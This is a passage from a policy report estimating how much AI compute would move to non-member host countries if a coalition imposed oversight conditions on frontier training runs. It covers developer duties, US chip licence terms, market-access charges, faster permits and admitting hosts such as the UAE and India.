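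The gap between the largest campuses is similar. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Stargate UAE, the UAE's largest site, would have 1,000 MW early that year. The Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana had roughly that much in autumn 2026, about a year and a half earlier.

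Whether a small flow matters therefore depends on which training runs members want to control. If they want to supervise only the most powerful model in the world, the leaked capacity is probably too small and too scattered to train it in 2030. If they want to approve every run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, almost any leakage is enough for an unapproved run, because a run at that threshold needs only about 11,600 GB200s (23 MW) for 100 days.

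Hosts already have sites large enough for the threshold run. Epoch AI lists DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor at 240 MW in January 2026, ten times what the run would need. A site's capacity does not show what it is used for, and several tenants may share it. A coalition worried about individual training runs would learn more from counting the runs above its threshold than from measuring capacity in gigawatts.

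### Published forecasts of regional shares

No published forecast appears to include an allied coalition, so existing forecasts are useful mainly as a baseline. Europe 2031's regional shares imply that, without any conditions, non-members other than China would have about 6% of the world's AI capacity. If frontier compute is distributed the same way, they would have 6 GW of it in 2030. Strict conditions, with the United States as a member, would raise that to about 11 GW.

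Their share would rise to about 12%. This is slightly more than the extra capacity alone would produce, because delays in member countries would reduce the world total to 91 GW. The US share would fall from 70% to about 63%. Campuses that moved abroad would account for about five of those seven points. Delays to American campuses would account for less than two, because they would reduce the world total as well as the American one.

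Deliberate investment could shift more compute between countries than leakage under strict conditions. In Europe 2031's ambitious scenario, Europe's share of global compute rises by about ten percentage points, nine of which come from the United States' share. Leakage would move about half as much.

The baseline shares are uncertain too. When Epoch AI projected American capacity in 2025, it assumed the United States would have 50% of the world total, well below the share it now estimates from customs records. Using 50% here would reduce the members' planned capacity in 2030 from 80 to 60 GW, but leakage would still be 5.2 GW, because demand to relocate projects would still be enough to fill the hosts' available capacity.

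China's share is the hardest to forecast. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of a chart of planned AI clusters to 2030 because it had too little information. China's share also depends on the unit of measurement. According to Europe 2031, China has about 11% of global AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. American chips that moved to the Gulf or Malaysia would therefore be a somewhat larger share of the world total in computing power than in gigawatts.

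## How members could reduce leakage

The estimate that strict conditions would move about 5 GW by 2030 assumes that the conditions apply only within members' borders. Members could reduce this leakage by extending the conditions beyond their borders, so that companies gain less by leaving, or by making it cheaper to stay.

### Duties on the developer or the model

A government can impose a duty on the company that develops a model instead of on the data centre. A developer that must report dangerous incidents, for example, then has the same duty whether it trains in Virginia or Abu Dhabi, so it has less reason to build abroad or to shift training runs between existing sites. A host country such as Malaysia also can't attract the developer by waiving the duty, because another government imposed it.

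Two laws of this kind are in force. The EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market or whose AI outputs people use in the EU, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in many proposals for strict conditions.

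The AI Office can demand documents, examine a model and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. That is more than the $0.9 billion it would save by moving a one-gigawatt site to the UAE to avoid medium conditions, but less than the $3.1 billion it would save by avoiding strict ones. The office's stronger threat is to restrict a model from the EU market, a power described in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026).

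California's SB 53 requires advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Because many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in the state, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers California one of the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers, along with the federal government. But the law's penalties are small. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A one-gigawatt site loses $1 million if it opens just over an hour late.

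SB 53 partly covers a gap in the European law. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. A developer could therefore train a model in Abu Dhabi, use it only to speed up its own research and have very few obligations under the European law. Under SB 53, the developer must still send California's emergency services office a confidential summary of its assessment of the risks from using the model internally.

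*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California is still deciding how to apply SB 53, including which companies it covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. Congress could also override the law. A House draft from June would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither appears to have become law by early December. The Senate version could make oversight stronger than it is now, because SB 53 gives California no power to block a model.

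Duties on developers require almost nothing from the host, but they depend on what the developer chooses to report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using cloud companies as a second source of information. A cloud company's billing and hardware data can probably show whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute it has used. The data can't show whether the customer ran a particular safety test unless the customer shares its code. American companies hold most of the world's AI compute, so an American record-keeping law could apply to much of the compute that leaks.

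The measure fails for developers outside the members' reach, such as an Emirati laboratory with no European customers and no American office. An American developer could try to avoid it by moving its headquarters, but persuading its staff and investors to accept the move would be much harder than renting a cluster in Johor.

### Whether leakage matters if the duties follow

If the same duties apply everywhere, leakage may take construction jobs and tax revenue from members without reducing their oversight. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its newest models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). No other government had to help. An order to stop a training run in Malaysia could likewise go to the developer's head office, and the company's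 engineers could comply from California.

The reply is that a government needs the host's help to check what the company says, or to act if the company refuses.

| Condition | What the home government can do alone | What still depends on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and customer checks | Require them from its own developers and cloud companies | Checks by local cloud companies |
| Inspections | Make the developer promise to admit inspectors | Visas, and entry to a local landlord's building |
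| Security standards | Set them for the developer's staff and equipment | Local police, and restraint by the host's own intelligence services |
| Approval of training runs | Forbid a run it knows about | Physical checks for undeclared runs |
| Power to stop a run | Order the company to stop | Cutting off the electricity if the company refuses |

A host country can also forbid companies to cooperate. Since 1996, an EU blocking statute has barred European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, and the UAE could pass a similar law to keep inspectors out of G42's buildings. Even a 30-day legal dispute over a stop order could let a developer complete another 30% of a 100-day training run.

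The US government can reach most of a large American developer's staff, bank accounts and future chips, so the developer would rarely gain by defying an order to stop a run. Undeclared runs are a bigger problem, because no government can stop a run it has not discovered. Cloud records would help governments find undeclared runs on rented chips, but would help much less where the developer owns the site.

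Leakage is nearly harmless under light conditions if the developer's home government is a member. Under medium conditions, members lose independent inspection. Under strict conditions, the loss depends on whether the United States belongs to the coalition. The EU can't order an American company to halt a training run in Texas, and its strongest powers apply once the finished model reaches the European market.

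The host also gains leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of global AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that compute offline. They compare this with OPEC's position in oil. The leakage estimated for 2030 would be a single-digit percentage of global AI compute, though split among five countries that may not act together.

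### Safety terms in American chip licences

The US government already sets terms for some of the chips it lets other countries buy, and it could add terms about training. A licence could require the buyer to report any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, wait for approval, admit inspectors and stop the run if told to. A buyer that broke the terms would get no more chips. These terms would apply to companies that developer duties don't cover, such as Saudi Arabia's Humain. They would also address the chip channel. If a cancelled British project freed chips for a Saudi buyer, the chips would come with the same conditions.

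The U.S. Department of Commerce says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will continuously monitor compliance with the terms of the November 2026 Qatar deal.

| Announced term | What it helps prevent | What a condition on training would add |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Theft and sabotage | Entry for safety inspectors |
| Remote-access security | Use by unapproved outsiders | Records of large training runs |
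| Know-your-customer checks | Hidden or prohibited customers | Approval of the customer's run, and a power to stop it |

Qatar has in effect accepted parts of the light and medium conditions, but their purpose there is to control who can use American chips. An American developer could pass every one of these checks and then train a model of any size in Qatar without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The department's announcement mentions no limit on training, no safety case and no power to stop a run. The worldwide chip rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the same month has the same purpose and does not address the safety of training.

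Licence terms would also miss most of the likely leakage, because American companies generally need a licence in only two of the five hosts, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Those two account for 1.05 GW, or 20%, of the 5.15 GW that the five could take by 2030 in the middle case. BIS could cover more by attaching terms to the exemptions. Adding large training runs to the reports that exporters already file for American companies in Malaysia would raise the covered share to 53%. If BIS also made the UAE's exemption for eight American companies depend on safety terms, the share would reach 77%. BIS would have to create a new licence requirement to cover the remaining 1.2 GW, which is in India.

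Only the United States can do this. Other members control some of the equipment that chip factories need, notably the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines. But withholding that equipment would reduce the supply of chips for everyone, which is far too broad a measure for governing a training run in Johor.

Even with the United States in the coalition, American negotiators might accept weak terms to secure a sale. The Commerce Department presents the Qatar deal as an increase in American exports that follows a partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. The penalty also takes effect slowly, since a site keeps working until it needs new chips.

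### Access to members' markets

Members could refuse to admit a model to their markets unless its training met their conditions, wherever the training took place. A developer that went to Saudi Arabia to avoid an approval process would still need that approval to sell in London. Carbon border adjustments apply the same principle to imported goods, and in economic models they cut average leakage from 14% to 6%. For AI, the rule would discourage both new construction abroad and the transfer of training runs to existing sites. It would not affect models that a developer keeps for its own use or sells only outside the coalition.

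No member government appears to make market access or public contracts depend on an inspection of the site where a model was trained. The AI Office's power to restrict models comes closest, but it enforces duties that apply to the provider wherever the data centre is.

Members could also charge for access instead of refusing it, as carbon border adjustments do. The charge needed to cancel the benefit of avoiding the conditions is

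charge as a share of sales = yearly cost avoided ÷ (yearly revenue × members' share of that revenue)

Strict conditions cost a one-gigawatt site $4.8 billion, or about $0.57 billion a year over twelve years. The site earns roughly $24 billion in its first full year. If members buy 80% of its output, a 3% charge on those sales is enough to cancel what the developer saves by avoiding the conditions. If they buy only 10%, the charge has to be 24%, and the developer might leave the market or pass the cost on to customers there. Market access is therefore a strong tool for a coalition that includes the United States, but a few small countries that used it would risk harming their own customers.

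A model's training location is harder to verify than a steelworks' carbon emissions. An auditor can check the emissions by comparing the steelworks' fuel purchases with its output, but a model's weights don't show where it was trained. Members would have to rely on data centre records, which are hard to check if the host country won't admit inspectors.

The origin of a model can also be ambiguous. Cursor has already trained one model with chips in both the United States and Europe, so a rule would need to limit the share of training done at uninspected sites, for example to 10% of the operations. A developer could still use a model trained in Abu Dhabi to write millions of worked examples and train a second model on them in Virginia. The second model would qualify unless the rule also covered such examples.

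Trade law favours rules about how a company trained a model over rules about where it did so. A ban on all models trained in Malaysia would be hard to defend as equal treatment, but requiring the same inspection everywhere would have a better chance. Governments have more freedom over their own purchases. They could start by requiring inspection for defence and health contracts, though a developer that refused would lose only those sales.

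### Admitting the UAE, India and other hosts

If the UAE, Qatar and India joined the coalition and enforced the strict conditions, the hosts still outside, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, would have room for only 2.35 GW in 2030, so leakage would fall by more than half from 5.2 GW. Joining would also bring the three countries' existing data centres under the conditions and prevent their governments from competing by relaxing rules.

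All three countries already belong to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative. Saudi Arabia had not yet joined at the start of 2026, when an American official said talks on its joining were in their "early stages", according to The National (2026). Membership shows that these governments want to work with the United States, but it does not commit them to any limits on training. The *Pax Silica Declaration* supports cooperation in enforcing policies that protect sensitive technologies from undue access or control. Members could build security standards on that provision, but the declaration does not mention approving or stopping training runs.

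The group's newer commitments point away from regulation. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Its signatories aim to "champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", The National reported. The UAE's delegation to the summit included G42, Core42 and the investor MGX, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Those companies would have to obey any conditions the UAE accepted, and they would presumably lobby for mild ones. Pax Silica is also a poor match for the coalition's likely core because it leaves out Canada. Bean lists that omission among the criticisms of the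 initiative.

Suppose the three hosts would join only if the coalition settled for medium conditions. If members accepted, they would bring 2.8 GW of potential leakage under inspection but give up the power to approve training runs across about 66 GW of their own frontier compute. That is a bad trade for a government that cares mainly about dangerous training runs, but a better one for a government that cares mainly about theft, since the security standards would apply in more places.

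Members could avoid the choice by asking new hosts for a narrower promise. The UAE might keep medium conditions for its own projects but agree not to host any training run that a member's regulator had refused or had not yet approved. It would have to learn about large runs and tell other governments about them, but it would not need its own experts to judge safety cases. Its existing agreement with Washington on customer checks might make it easier to collect and share this information.

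The promise's value would depend on its enforcement. An Emirati inspector who found an undeclared run at G42's Abu Dhabi campus would be reporting on a company that the president's brother controls. Joint inspections and a rule suspending chip exemptions after a serious breach would help. India would also expect a real part in writing the rules.

### Faster permits and grid connections

Members can also offset the burden of the conditions by reviewing companies' data centres faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a fast-track review for data centres that meet criteria such as clean power or investment in the grid, and members could add the coalition's conditions to those criteria. They also suggest mutual fast tracks for investment among allies, and argue that governments should not spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry. Faster review reduces both the gain from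 building abroad and the capacity that members lose to delay.

Strict conditions delay a one-gigawatt site by six months and add compliance costs equivalent to another nine weeks of delay, so permits issued about eight months sooner would offset both. For medium conditions, four and a half months would be enough. The table applies smaller time savings to the middle case for 2030, with the United States as a member.

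| Time saved by faster permits | Remaining cost of strict conditions | Leakage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8 billion | 5.2 GW |
| 3 months | $3.0 billion | 4.9 GW |
| 6 months | $1.3 billion | 2.0 GW |
| 8 months | under $0.1 billion | 0.1 GW |

The first three months have little effect because more companies want to leave than the host countries have room for. When one company decides to stay, another takes its place abroad. Small concessions would therefore look like a failure, even though they would still open members' own sites sooner.

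Saving eight months is more plausible in Britain, where it is about a quarter of the time a typical project takes from approval to operation, than in America, where it is a third. Grid procedures offer the most room for improvement. In 2024, American power projects above 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect and needed another 35 to start operating, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But faster permits don't increase the supply of transformers or turbines, and the turbine maker GE Vernova has sold out through 2028.

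The offer has to be conditional, because if every data centre gets a quicker permit, those that avoid the conditions elsewhere in the coalition benefit just as much. National governments also need help from states, local councils and grid operators, some of which face voters who oppose data centres altogether. Moving one project to the front of a queue makes other customers wait unless the grid expands. Non-member hosts can also respond. The UAE, for example, can simply direct its state-owned utilities to serve an AI project first.

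Fast permits would undo much of the delay that the coalition's conditions cause, which is a problem if the coalition wants to slow AI development. They suit members that want the same amount of construction under better supervision.

### Waiting for wide agreement or starting alone

Heim and colleagues argue that their oversight scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. A coalition without the United States is estimated to lose about 3 GW to other countries under strict conditions, which supports their view. A campus built in Texas or Abu Dhabi would stay there for years even if members later repealed the rule, so starting too early could do lasting damage to the members' industry.

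Acting early also exposes a government to pressure to retreat. The EU originally planned to apply its duties for high-risk AI systems in August 2026. Industry and member states objected that key technical standards were not ready, Cooley reports, and the EU postponed important deadlines. But the amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The EU kept its original date for enforcing the rules on the models most relevant to this report.

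Supporters of starting alone point out that waiting also carries risks. Ziosi writes that early rules may entrench bad policy while late ones leave society exposed, and presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules. If members wait until 2029, companies will have committed most of the capacity planned for 2030 without building in any monitoring. Agreement may also never come, because a host that profits from staying outside has a reason to keep refusing.

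Other governments may follow one that starts alone. After California enacted SB 53, New York and Illinois enacted their own frontier AI laws, with similar requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53. However, the law mainly requires reports and has a maximum penalty of $1 million, so it is a weak test of whether companies would leave. It provides almost no evidence of how they would respond to a law that could delay a finished campus for six months.

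The two positions conflict less if the conditions are separated by cost. Light conditions add so little cost that members would lose almost nothing by starting now, even without the United States. Under strict conditions, early movers could lose a large share of their new capacity, so members could adopt these conditions in advance but delay their effect until enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used such a trigger, taking effect only after industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it.

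Kyoto reached its 55% threshold without the United States, but an AI coalition could not. All countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18% of AI compute, so a 55% threshold would give the United States a veto. A 15% threshold would avoid this only if nearly all the other countries with large AI data centres joined, probably including the UAE, Malaysia and India.
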